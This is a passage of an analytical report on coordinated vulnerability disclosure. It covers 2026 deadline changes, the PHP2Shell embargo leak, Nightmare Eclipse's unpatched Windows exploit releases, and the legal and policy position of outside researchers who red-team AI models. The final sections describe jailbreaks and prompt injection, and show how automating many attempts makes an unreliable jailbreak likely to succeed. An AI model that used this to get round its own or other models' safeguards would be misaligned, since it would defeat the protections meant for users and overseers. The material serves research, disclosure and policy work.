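Project Zero applies the same deadline to hardware, and says this has encouraged companies to invest more in hardware security, though it gives no figures. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows an exception if publication would probably cause very widespread harm that a delay would help prevent. The team has granted five exceptions in twelve years, covering ten flaws. The longest was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors, which it held back for 216 days. Four flaws in Samsung's Exynos phone modems got 136 to 174 days. The other five flaws were in software, and attackers were already exploiting four of them. The deadline for flaws already being exploited is normally seven days.

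The 216 days are about as long as the Nijmegen team gave NXP, which was not enough time to replace every card. Silvanovich advised vendors to plan how to protect customers without a patch, since attackers may find a flaw before honest researchers do.

### Anthropic's shorter deadlines

Anthropic uses its Claude AI models to find flaws in other people's software. Three days after Google's announcement, it shortened its own 90-day deadline. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) allows 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for all others, if they are reported on or after January 1, 2027. Under Google's schedule, the 30-day limit for serious flaws begins a year later.

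Anthropic's policy is more flexible in other ways. Anthropic will agree on a different schedule for software that is hard to update, such as systems that run critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. It will send a patch or workaround with its report where possible, and will agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports. The deadlines do not apply to findings that no human has reviewed.

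Anthropic will also wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, down from 45. Silvanovich considers this kind of delay meaningless, but it may still hold back unskilled attackers.

Anthropic had not always kept to its old deadline. It said some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still unpublished, and it gave the affected projects 30 more days. A deadline that a company can let pass puts less pressure on vendors than Project Zero's automatic one.

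### How much risk a shorter embargo removes

Google and Anthropic both justify shorter deadlines by saying that rediscovery has become more common. Anthropic says it is seeing a higher rate, but neither company gives a number in its announcement. The table uses the constant-rate formula applied earlier to the 2017 estimates to show how much the rate matters. The 50 and 90 percent rates are hypothetical.

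| Share of flaws found again within a year | 90 days | 60 days | 45 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent, the highest 2017 estimate | 5.4% | 3.6% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 50 percent, hypothetical | 16% | 11% | 8.2% | 5.5% |
| 90 percent, hypothetical | 43% | 32% | 25% | 17% |

If the yearly chance that someone else finds the same flaw had risen from 20 to 50 percent, a 30-day embargo would carry about the same risk as a 90-day embargo did before. This is a reasonable argument for 30 days, but it ignores late vendors. If a vendor needs 70 days whatever the deadline, then at the 50 percent rate there is about a 7 percent chance that someone else finds the flaw between day 30 and day 70. Publishing on day 30 reveals the flaw to every attacker for those 40 days. A shorter deadline therefore protects users only if it makes enough vendors work faster.

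The best-known sign that rediscovery has increased comes from Google's bug bounty program. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports 15 times as many duplicate submissions as in 2023. This count would rise with the total number of submissions even if the rate of duplicates stayed the same. Many bounty hunters probably also give similar models the same targets, which would make duplicates more likely. Like the duplicates counted in 2017, the figure doesn't show how often attackers find the same bugs.

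### Whether vendors can fix bugs this quickly

The strongest argument against short deadlines is that AI has sped up finding bugs more than fixing them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws. Anthropic said that more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched (Fortune, 2026). The figure was high partly because the flaws had been found recently, but a Microsoft meeting the next month showed how quickly a backlog can build up.

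ProPublica viewed a recording of the meeting and the slides. In April, Mythos found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents at work, and it found even more in the first half of May. The SharePoint team planned to fix the critical bugs first, start on the important ones in August, and then turn to about 300 moderate ones. If outsiders had reported the April bugs under a 90-day deadline, many of the important ones would have become public before Microsoft fixed them.

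The managers were also trying to act before others rediscovered the bugs. They treated May 31 as the day when the rest of the world would have a comparable model, and agreed with an engineer who said that adversaries could then find the same bugs. One employee found it reassuring that attackers did not have the source code, but colleagues pointed out that parts of it had leaked over the years.

Microsoft told ProPublica that it was investing in people and AI tools to handle the growing number of flaws. It released patches for more than 200 bugs in June and more than 600 on July 14, so it could increase its output when it had to. According to ProPublica's earlier reporting, the company had long understaffed its security response center because it saw fixing flaws as a cost. The backlog is a good reason not to publish hundreds of SharePoint bugs at once, but it doesn't show that Microsoft was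 already working as fast as it could. Leaving the moderate bugs until last is also risky, because Mythos can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

People who maintain software in their spare time can't hire more staff. PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) suggests that they might ask for up to two weeks to make a first assessment, which would use almost half of a 30-day deadline before any repair had started. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports a warning from the security researcher Marcus Hutchins that maintainers would burn out and give up. It also quotes Silvanovich's reply that volunteer projects had fixed every bug Project Zero reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, except for one that took 31.

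This is the best evidence that 30 days is realistic, but Project Zero writes unusually good reports and often suggests a patch. Maintainers must also sort through much worse reports. Between July and October 2026, the security team for the programming language PHP published 15 flaws and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce (@IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？*). It was also working on two critical flaws, which took more than twice as long as the new deadlines would allow.

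### PHP2Shell: a ten-week embargo

Roughly 70 percent of websites run PHP on their servers. The two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. According to *News Archive* (2026), PHP's advisory page, one of them arises when PHP runs out of memory while setting up its record of a request. The cleanup code may then treat the half-finished record as valid. With the other, a later request may use leftover internal data whose memory PHP has already released.

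A developer working for the PHP Foundation had noticed signs of the memory problem in 2024. Nobody had shown how to attack it, and the proposed repairs risked breaking existing programs. The security team tried to agree on a repair but could not. The foundation later called this a "structural failure". The foundation had one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*.

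On August 11, 2026, the security company Calif reported a working attack, and the repair became urgent. Calif was working under an OpenAI program, and OpenAI independently identified the same cause that day. The security company Wiz reported another method of attack on August 24, and OpenAI reported more in September. This rediscovery within six weeks fits the view that a 90-day embargo has become riskier, although one famous case can't establish how often flaws are rediscovered.

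The PHP team planned to release the fix on October 22. It gave the patch in advance to Linux distributions and other companies that package PHP, so that their users could update at the same time. Project Zero normally declines to share its reports this way because doing so has led to leaks and slower repairs. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. For example, if 50 organizations know about a flaw and each independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will.

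The secret lasted ten weeks and then came apart in a day. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) relays the foundation's account of the times:

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 20, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers spread online, with a wrong severity score but no technical details |
| October 20, 19:30 | PHP announces that a fix is coming and moves the release forward a day |
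| October 20, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly posts a video of its attack working |
| October 21, 07:41 | Chainguard, a company that had received the patch in advance, releases software containing it |
| October 21, 14:00 | The planned time for PHP's release to everyone |

The first leak came from a self-employed consultant who posted the numbers on the forum Hacker News to warn other PHP users. The consultant said a contact had told him there was no embargo (Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*). Akamai, which sells protection against web attacks, was more critical of a researcher who published a proof of concept before the patch came out, and of companies that raced to be the first to confirm the flaws.

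Chainguard's early release caused the sharpest dispute. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he acted because attackers were already exploiting the flaws. If so, he had a good reason not to wait. The PHP Foundation replied that it had found no working public exploit, and that Chainguard had let attackers study the fix more than six hours before most users could install it. Lorenc later apologized for the extra stress on PHP's maintainers but stood by the decision. 24 Chasa's *Изкуственият интелект откри критичен пропуск в програмния език PHP* reports that he described the amount of evidence needed to break an embargo as a gray zone.

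The confirmed facts favor the foundation. Security firms had recorded attempted attacks before the release, but the first confirmed successful attack, on decoy servers, became known several days after it (Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí*). Lorenc may still have seen attacks that others missed.

Lorenc also said that one of the researchers had mentioned that a PHP bug was coming, and that his team found the same bugs that night with an AI model. The disclosure specialist Katie Moussouris, who relates his account in *PHP2Shell* (2026), wrote that "a hint is a disclosure in skilled hands." Project Zero's notices also name the product, so they may give away more than Willis expected. Nobody else has confirmed Lorenc's account, and he had an interest in showing that the bugs were easy to find.

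### After the release

The release came 71 days after Calif's report. A strict 30-day deadline would have made the flaws public on September 10, almost six weeks before the fix, and a 60-day deadline would have done so on October 10. The team had stalled for two years without a deadline, so an earlier one might have sped it up, but by August it was already treating the repair as its top priority, and it needed to avoid breaking other people's programs. This case supports negotiating deadlines, as Anthropic is willing to do, more than applying them automatically.

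Fear of the flaws disrupted many websites. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations to consider taking offline any system they couldn't fix. Sites run by London's Metropolitan Police and some Dutch government services were taken down, as were parts of Wikipedia. Three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts thought people had overestimated the threat. Real servers were harder to attack than the demonstrations suggested, partly because an attacker had to know exactly which build of PHP the server ran.

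Later reports described more serious attacks. Check Point found attackers using the flaws against its security gateways from October 30, in some cases to install destructive tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities*. Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) reported that suspected Chinese hackers had broken into a network affiliated with the US government. These attacks came after the fix was available, so they are poor evidence that the leak caused the damage. According to the research company Censys, more than half of over 50 million exposed servers were still unpatched in mid-November. Akamai had cited estimates of two to five million exposed machines, so the total is uncertain.

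Many of those servers ran versions of PHP that the project no longer supported, and their owners may never install a fix. Keeping the details secret for another 30 days would have done little to protect those servers. The PHP team handled a related but much less likely attack differently. On October 23 it published the flaw without a patch and told users which setting to switch off, then released the fix on November 19.

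## Microsoft and Nightmare Eclipse, 2026

In April 2026, a researcher calling himself Nightmare Eclipse began publishing working exploits for Windows flaws without waiting for Microsoft to fix them. By his own account, he did it for revenge. Attackers used at least three of the exploits. Of the recent cases, this is the hardest for supporters of publication to defend. But Microsoft's response alarmed many researchers who disapproved of what he had done.

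### Six exploits in six weeks

The first exploit, BlueHammer, appeared on April 3 on GitHub, a code-sharing site that Microsoft owns. It attacked Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, and let someone with an ordinary account on a computer take full control of it. The Russian magazine Хакер's *Восемь 0-day против Microsoft* (2026) reports that Will Dormann, an analyst at the security company Tharros, confirmed that the exploit worked. Two more exploits for Defender followed within two weeks, and another three came in May. Clubic's *Microsoft tente-t-il de faire taire un chercheur ?* dates the last of the six to May 17.

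| Exploit | What it does | Published | Fixed | Attacks reported by late May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueHammer | Gives full control through Defender | April 3 | April 14 | From April 10 |
| RedSun | Gives full control through Defender | By April 16 | Probably by late May | From April 16 |
| UnDefend | Stops Defender from getting updates | By April 16 | Probably by late May | From April 16 |
| YellowKey | Gets past BitLocker disk encryption with a USB stick and a restart | May | June 9 | None confirmed |
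| GreenPlasma | Gives an ordinary user more control of Windows | May | June 9 | None confirmed |
| MiniPlasma | Does the same through a Windows driver | May | Not yet fixed around June 1 | None confirmed |

Reports conflict on when Microsoft fixed RedSun and UnDefend. Clubic wrote after May 27 that neither had an official fix. But The Record's *Microsoft calls zero-day releases ‘never justifiable’ as researcher threatens to drop more* cited Microsoft's patch advisories for both. HotHardware's *Microsoft Faces Backlash Over Criminal Probe Threat Against Security Researcher* also described both as addressed. iThome's *Nightmare-Eclipse*, a Taiwanese news page on the dispute, lists the June fixes for YellowKey and GreenPlasma.

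The security company Huntress saw attackers use BlueHammer four days before the fix came out, and the other two Defender exploits before the flaws they used had been fixed. According to Contropiano's *Il fragile patto di fiducia della cybersecurity* (2026), Huntress observed all three during an intrusion at one company, and none seems to have succeeded there. Microsoft's advisories confirmed that attackers had exploited all three flaws. CISA added BlueHammer to its catalog of flaws under attack on April 22 and the other two on May 20, according to Clubic and *Policy Pulse*. The listings do not show how many people the attacks harmed.

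### What the researcher alleged

According to Simpson, Nightmare Eclipse said he had reported the flaws to Microsoft, with exploit code, before publishing them. Microsoft said nobody had shared the details with it beforehand. Nightmare Eclipse also accused the company of withholding bounty payments, removing his name from at least one advisory, and deleting the account he used to report flaws. The Record noted that nobody had verified these complaints.

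The claim about the account matters most because, if true, Microsoft had shut him out of the channel it later blamed him for not using. SecurityWeek reported as fact that Microsoft had disabled the account. But a Microsoft spokesperson said the company does not remove accounts from its researcher portal and could not confirm which account he meant, according to The Record's *Microsoft says it will not pursue security researchers after zero-day backlash*. In a post that CSO Online (2026) quoted, he wrote of "the Microsoft account I used to report bugs to you with". Both sides could be telling the truth if Microsoft closed his general login and not a portal account, but there is no public evidence of this.

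Microsoft credited two other researchers with finding BlueHammer, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft hits out over irresponsible vulnerability disclosure*. That partly supports his complaint about missing credit, but the two may have found the flaw independently. If they reported it before he published on April 3, Microsoft already knew about it.

MiniPlasma is more embarrassing for Microsoft. Clubic cites an analysis by the security firm Barracuda Networks, which found that MiniPlasma exploited a flaw Google's Project Zero had identified in 2020. The fix had apparently never reached Windows 11. If so, the flaw still had no lasting fix more than five years after it was privately reported, and Microsoft was wrong to say that it had not received the details of any of the six flaws.

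Other researchers had complained about Microsoft. The Record lists several examples, including a public complaint in 2024 from the Zero Day Initiative, which had reported a flaw under active attack and heard nothing when Microsoft patched it. Haifei Li of the security company Check Point said that Microsoft did not tell him when it fixed a flaw he had reported.

In September Nightmare Eclipse identified himself as Abdelhamid Naceri, a former member of the Microsoft team that handles reports of flaws. Хакер's *Nightmare Eclipse раскрыл свою личность и опубликовал новый 0-day-эксплоит* (2026) describes the dismissal letter he posted. Microsoft gave him notice in March 2025, a few months before he expected to get permanent residence in Germany. He challenged the dismissal in a Cologne labor court and lost. He said he had turned down a settlement of €55,000 plus a year's salary because he wanted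 to stay in the country.

He also admitted lying when he said Microsoft had sued him. This doesn't disprove his other claims, but it is a good reason not to rely on his word alone about the deleted account or the earlier reports.

### The Digital Crimes Unit

Microsoft responded to the releases on May 27 in *A shared responsibility* (2026). It listed the six exploits by name and said that releasing such code for unpatched flaws was "never justifiable". It also said its Digital Crimes Unit, which files civil lawsuits and refers cases to the police, would "continue bringing cases against these actors and those that enable their criminal activity".

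The phrase "these actors" literally refers to the criminals who attack Microsoft's customers. The company did not name Nightmare Eclipse or say that publishing an exploit is a crime. But two sentences earlier it had said that releases like his put exploits "into the hands of bad actors", and a person who does that could easily count as enabling them. He had also just lost the accounts he used to publish. Notebookcheck reports that his GitHub account disappeared around May 23 and that GitLab, a rival site, suspended him a few days later for hosting exploit code.

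Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty program, objected to the phrase "responsible disclosure" in the post. Microsoft had dropped the term in 2010, partly at her urging, because it implies that anyone who does not comply is irresponsible. She called the mention of the Digital Crimes Unit "over the top", according to The Next Web's *Microsoft threatened a security researcher with criminal prosecution*.

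Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who had worked at Microsoft, asked whether writing and sharing exploits was now a crime. Windows Central quotes him doubting that Microsoft could defend that position in court. Judge O'Toole's ruling in the Boston subway case partly supports his doubt, but it concerned a conference talk, and a court might see ready-to-run code differently. Beaumont did not support the releases themselves.

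On June 1 Microsoft said on social media that it had "no intention to pursue action against individuals conducting or publishing their security research", but that it would still work with the police when someone "breaks the law and engages in malicious activity causing real harm to our customers". It also admitted that some of its dealings with researchers had "fallen short". Simpson thought Microsoft should have distinguished between research and malicious activity from the start. Microsoft's exact position is still uncertain, because five days earlier it had said that uncoordinated releases have "real-world consequences", and it did not say whether it would ever treat such a release as malicious.

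Microsoft does not appear to have taken him to court. In November, Punto Informatico's *SignDrop* reported that Microsoft had threatened legal action but in the end did nothing. There could be a criminal investigation that has not been made public. *Research Threats* nevertheless lists the episode as a confirmed threat, so its total includes at least one public statement that named nobody.

### The releases continued

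Despite both statements, Nightmare Eclipse published at least eight more exploits by mid-November. The first, RoguePlanet, came out a few hours after Microsoft's June update (Constantin, 2026, *The researcher Microsoft threatened just dropped a seventh Windows zero-day*). The next monthly update was five weeks away, although RoguePlanet attacked Defender, which Microsoft can update between monthly releases. He seems to have picked the date to expose users for as long as possible. In April he had promised to answer every Microsoft patch with a new exploit.

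By August 13 the count had reached ten, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's nemesis returns*. *Nightmare Eclipse Drops CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Avast Zero-Day Exploits* (Arghire, 2026) describes the exploits he released in September for products from three other companies. Later that month he released BigDiskBuster, which fills the disk with hidden files whenever Defender tries to update, causing the update to fail.

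His November release, SignDrop, used a Windows security measure from 2025 to take over the machine. Naceri estimated that 80 percent of Windows installations were vulnerable, but Dormann could reproduce the attack on only one of his many test machines, according to Clubic's *Cette nouvelle faille zero-day détourne un dispositif de sécurité de Windows 11*. Microsoft said that Defender blocked the exploit and that it had seen no attacks using it.

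### Microsoft's argument and the critics' answer

Microsoft has a stronger case here than Culp had in 2001, because the five worms he cited exploited flaws that already had patches. When attackers started using BlueHammer, Windows users had no patch to install. The exploits were also ready to run. If a vendor treats such releases as an ordinary disagreement about manners, other people with a grudge may publish exploits too.

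The critics worried about how Microsoft's post would affect other people who read it, though most did not defend the releases. Coordinated disclosure depends on people reporting flaws voluntarily, and a researcher can't know how the company will judge the way she found a flaw or a later disagreement about the publication date. Simpson argued that criminal-law language makes such a researcher consider the risks of reporting. If she consults a lawyer first, Microsoft loses time it could have used to write a patch. Simpson also expected smaller companies to copy Microsoft's tone.

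Moussouris went further, saying that publishing a zero-day is not the worst thing a researcher can do: "Non-disclosure is far worse." She said that threats from vendors drive researchers to stay silent. Whether silence is worse depends on how soon an attacker would find the same flaw. AI models now find flaws quickly, so her ranking is more convincing than it would have been at the rediscovery rates measured in 2017.

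There is little direct evidence that Microsoft's post drove anyone away. Many researchers responded by describing their own bad experiences, and surveys have found that legal threats affect some people's work. Nightmare Eclipse claimed that other researchers had approached him after "recent events" and that some had given him flaws to publish. If this is true, Microsoft lost private reports within days because of the post, but he had a strong motive to make the claim. Microsoft could test the critics' claim by comparing the number and quality of reports it received before and after May 27.

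### How much harm publication caused

The attacks in April show that publication helped at least some intruders. Huntress found his exploits on a machine that attackers had broken into, which is better evidence than timing alone. But those intruders were already inside, and without BlueHammer they would probably have tried another way to gain full control. Nobody knows how many attacks would have happened if he had not published the exploits. Another attacker might already have known about the flaw, since two other researchers had apparently found it. Investigators could search old records for earlier attacks, as Bilge and Dumitraş did.

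Rediscovery rates allow a rough estimate of the risk of reporting the flaw privately. Microsoft fixed BlueHammer 11 days after Nightmare Eclipse published it. Suppose a fix had taken equally long after a private report. At a rediscovery rate of 20 percent a year, the highest 2017 estimate, the chance of an attacker independently finding the flaw before the fix would have been about 0.7 percent. Even at a hypothetical 90 percent a year, it would have been about 7 percent. Publication gave attackers the exploit immediately, and they were using it within a week.

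That comparison assumes that Microsoft would have acted just as fast without public pressure. His supporters would dispute this, and MiniPlasma gives them a reason to. But a slow or hostile vendor justifies setting a deadline, and perhaps publishing a description of the flaw when it passes, not releasing working code with no deadline.

Even if Microsoft did delete his account, he had other options. He could have reported the flaws to CERT/CC, with its 45-day limit, or offered them to the Zero Day Initiative. If he feared Microsoft would deny the flaws, he could have given the code privately to an outside expert such as Dormann, who could have confirmed them without making the code available to criminals. As a former member of Microsoft's response team, he was better placed than most finders to know about these options. His grievance against Microsoft also gave him no reason to publish exploits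 for CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Avast products.

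## Outside researchers who find flaws in AI models

Nightmare Eclipse could still study Windows despite his quarrel with Microsoft, because he could run it on his own computer. People who test a commercial AI model usually depend on its maker for every attempt, because the model runs on the company's machines and only account holders can use it. Trying to make a system fail or do harm is called red-teaming. Researchers who do it often look for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce something its safeguards should block, such as instructions for making a weapon.

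### What a tester risks

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues compared the rules of seven AI companies. The terms of service for popular models, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibited jailbreaking and other ways of bypassing safeguards. They also let the company take legal action against a tester or close the tester's account without giving a reason or allowing an appeal.

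The most likely penalty for outside researchers is losing their accounts. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. They describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist who reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning, explanation or refund, and blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account. Southen co-wrote the paper, so this is his side of the story.

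An academic who loses an account may also be unable to do unrelated work. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who chose milder subjects for this reason, or shared their results only with friends. Many preferred to study Meta's Llama models, which anyone could download and test without an account. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who did the research anyway. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out anyone who gave up, so it can't show how many did.

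Lawsuits are a more distant risk. A company might claim that a jailbreak is unauthorized access under the CFAA, or that it bypasses a technical lock under section 1201. But an account holder has permission to send prompts, and *Van Buren* leaves unclear whether a safeguard that a cleverly worded prompt can defeat counts as a barrier to access. OpenAI made a similar accusation when it tried to have the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit dismissed, alleging that the newspaper's testing of ChatGPT amounted to hacking. This shows that a company may treat unwelcome prompts as hacking, but not that OpenAI would sue a safety researcher, since the *Times* was gathering evidence for a lawsuit.

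Some tests can be illegal even if the company approves of them. In many places it is a crime to create or possess sexual images of children, including artificial ones, so a researcher who tests whether an image model will produce them may commit a crime if it does.

### A legal and a technical safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises. One is a legal safe harbor modeled on HackerOne's statement for software, in which a company treats good-faith research as authorized and promises not to sue. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

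The AI companies' existing promises protected people who looked for ordinary security problems, such as a way into someone else's account. The proposal would extend that protection to people who got a model to produce hate speech, dangerous instructions or anything else its usage policy forbids. Companies would also no longer be the only judges of whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had both reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question, so researchers could not know beforehand whether they would be protected.

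A promise not to sue doesn't keep an account open, so the technical safe harbor deals with suspensions. A company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, and would restore any that it had suspended by mistake. Longpre and colleagues suggested two ways to run this. A university or another independent body could approve researchers and give them access through its own keys, and would answer for any misuse of those keys. Otherwise the company could review suspensions afterwards, in these steps:

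1. Before testing, the researcher registers a name, an affiliation, the account's key, the forbidden topics the work will touch and a timetable.
2. The company's monitoring flags the account for breaking the usage policy.
3. Staff look for a registration. If they find none, they may suspend the account.
4. If they find one, they consider an exemption, partly on the basis of whether the researcher belongs to a recognized institution.
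5. A researcher whose account they suspend anyway can appeal, ideally to independent reviewers.

The legal promise carries little risk for an honest company, because anyone who breaks the rules loses the protection. The technical promise is harder to make. Finding a flaw in a mail program harms nobody by itself, but a successful test of a model may produce dangerous instructions, and closing accounts is one of a company's main ways to prevent that. An attacker could also pose as a researcher or steal a registered key. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that distinguishing researchers from attackers was the main difficulty and that the tradeoffs needed more study.

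Step 4 may also favor the researchers who need help least. In the San Diego experiment, companies gave permission to academics far more often than to independent researchers. Southen listed no institution on the paper, so he might do badly under the procedure he and his co-authors proposed.

OpenAI responded to an early draft of Longpre and colleagues' paper by extending its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", although the researchers still found its scope ambiguous. This suggests that a company can promise at least some of the legal protection without much trouble.

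### The refused copyright exemption

Supporters of AI research also asked the US government for an exemption from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. It would have covered "trustworthiness" research, including studies of biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. Shira Perlmutter, who headed the U.S. Copyright Office, recommended against the exemption in the office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), and the Library of Congress took her advice.

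Perlmutter reasoned that the researchers' problems came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201. Levy's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* quotes her reasoning that an exemption therefore "would not ameliorate their concerns". She thought legislators or another agency might be better able to help. IPWatchdog reported that Suzy Wilson, an official in her office, told reporters the refusal was not a judgment on the research itself. The Commerce Department's NTIA, which the office must consult, had supported enabling such research.

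The reasoning fits Southen's case, since Midjourney didn't need section 1201 to close his account. But the record companies' letter to the Princeton team showed that a company can threaten researchers with the statute without winning a case under it. An exemption would have weakened such a threat. Researchers can now cite the office's view that their work falls outside section 1201, but that view protects them less reliably than an exemption would.

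The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) opened its next rulemaking on June 9, but it will not automatically reconsider the refusal. The simplified renewal process applies only to existing exemptions, so supporters of AI research would need to petition for a new one and argue their case again.

### Ten state bills

State legislatures have begun to regulate the companies that build the largest models. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), Disclose.io reviewed ten bills from seven states. Four were already law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills generally require developers to publish a safety framework, plan for catastrophic risks and report incidents. They neither create an offense for researchers nor give them a safe harbor.

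The review mainly covers people who use a model to test other systems with the owner's permission. Developers that must plan for cyberattacks have one more reason to refuse a request that could come from a tester or an attacker. Disclose.io calls this an inference and notes that AI companies already refused such requests before the bills were drafted. The same refusals affect people who test the model itself, because testing its safeguards against hacking means sending it requests it should refuse.

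The bills differ in wording, which could affect whether they cover authorized security tests. A Michigan bill covers any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", regardless of whether the system's owner agreed to the test. California's law and several others cover only a model acting without meaningful human oversight, which excludes most human testers but might include an automated scanner on an authorized job. The thresholds are far above any harm an ordinary test could cause. In Michigan's bill, for instance, a critical risk involves more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But Disclose.io is concerned that companies will restrict any ability that could in theory contribute to such a disaster.

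Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access that lacks or exceeds authorization and damages data or a system. An authorized test therefore falls outside the definition. This helps a tester hired to examine a company's network, but not someone who tests an AI model in violation of its owner's terms.

### What 264 vendors accept

A researcher who decides to report an AI flaw may find nowhere to send it. Piao, Li and Woods of the University of Edinburgh looked for disclosure policies at 264 companies with substantial AI products (*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, 2025). They took the companies from lists in nine AI categories published by Gartner, a market research firm, then searched bounty platforms, the companies' websites and the standard file where a site can list its security contact. They found 168 policies, of which 48 mentioned AI flaws.

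The researchers divided the AI material in those 48 policies into 422 passages. Two of them independently classified 100 passages and reached a kappa score of 0.816, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. One researcher then classified the rest. They also used archived pages to track changes in the policies up to August 2025.

Ninety-six companies, or 36 percent, had no public channel for reporting any kind of flaw. Only 18 percent mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that supply models, 48 percent addressed AI and only 8 percent had no channel. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67 percent offered some kind of safe harbor, compared with 18 percent of the others. However, a company may limit its safe harbor to conventional security research.

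A company whose policy leaves out AI may still act on reports of AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, had no rule on AI flaws but had fixed some that people reported. Piao and colleagues also could not see private bounty programs or internal testing, so their results show only what an outsider can find out before deciding whether to report a flaw.

The table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded some common types of AI flaw.

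| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the user should not see | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction: copying a model by studying its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection: instructions planted in text that the model reads | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination: false statements presented as fact | 1 | 6 |

Of the eleven policies that addressed jailbreaks, three (27 percent) included them in scope. The sample is too small to support a precise estimate for the industry, but it shows that even companies that considered jailbreaks usually excluded them.

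The companies were most willing to accept reports of flaws that expose customers' data or let somebody copy their model. Customers and vendors both benefit when data leaks are fixed, while copying a model mainly threatens the vendor's intellectual property. The policies were much less consistent about harmful output, which can hurt people who are neither the vendor nor its customer. Content problems such as misinformation and discrimination made up 41 percent of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues compared with the policies, but only 5 percent of vendors accepted reports about them. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably overstates the share of content problems.

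### Why vendors exclude jailbreaks

Google excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and because preventing them completely may be infeasible. The first reason fairly distinguishes jailbreaks from ordinary security flaws, in which an attacker harms someone else's account. It is convincing when a user gets a model to write something rude, but much less so when the answer helps the user defraud or injure another person.

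Other companies had similar reasons for excluding AI flaws in general. Seven said the behavior was expected, eight wanted evidence of real harm, and five said results were hard to reproduce. OpenAI argued that problems with a model are a poor fit for a bounty because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

Piao and colleagues add, in the vendors' favor, that nobody expects a spell-checker to stop correcting an abusive letter, so it is unusual to call a tool insecure because it helps its user do something bad. But AI companies advertise safeguards and forbid users to evade them. Once a company claims that its model will refuse certain requests, evidence that it doesn't is useful to the public, whether or not anyone calls the failure a vulnerability.

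A vendor can exclude a flaw from its bounty and still accept reports of it. OpenAI and seven other vendors directed AI problems to a separate channel that paid nothing. Google had a separate program for abuse risks. Anthropic asked for reports about the safety of its models and ran a bounty for them, but only people it invited could take part. An outsider without an invitation could report a jailbreak but had less reason to expect payment or a detailed reply.

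### How an AI flaw differs from a software bug

The vendors' reasons point to real differences from the flaws for which coordinated disclosure was designed. A typical software exploit works every time on a given version of a program, but an AI model may answer the same prompt differently on each attempt. If a jailbreak works with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

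1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose a jailbreak works once in 100 attempts. An engineer who tries it ten times has a 90 percent chance of failing every time and may close the report. An attacker who automates 300 attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. When a jailbreak is hard to reproduce, it therefore makes sense to ask for a measured success rate rather than assume the flaw is harmless.

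Checking the repair takes even more work. To show with 95 percent confidence that a jailbreak now works less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester would need about 3,000 attempts in a row to fail. Sending thousands of forbidden prompts is likely to get an account suspended, so such testing is difficult without a technical safe harbor.

A single AI flaw may affect many companies. Some jailbreaks work on models from several developers, and a model may also be built into other firms' products. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *FLARE-AI* that Anthropic's Claude is available through its website, a programming interface or a product such as Cursor. Developers told them that a useful report identifies the model, its version, how the tester reached it and where the tester was. A company may also change a model without telling users, and outsiders can then no longer repeat the original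 test.

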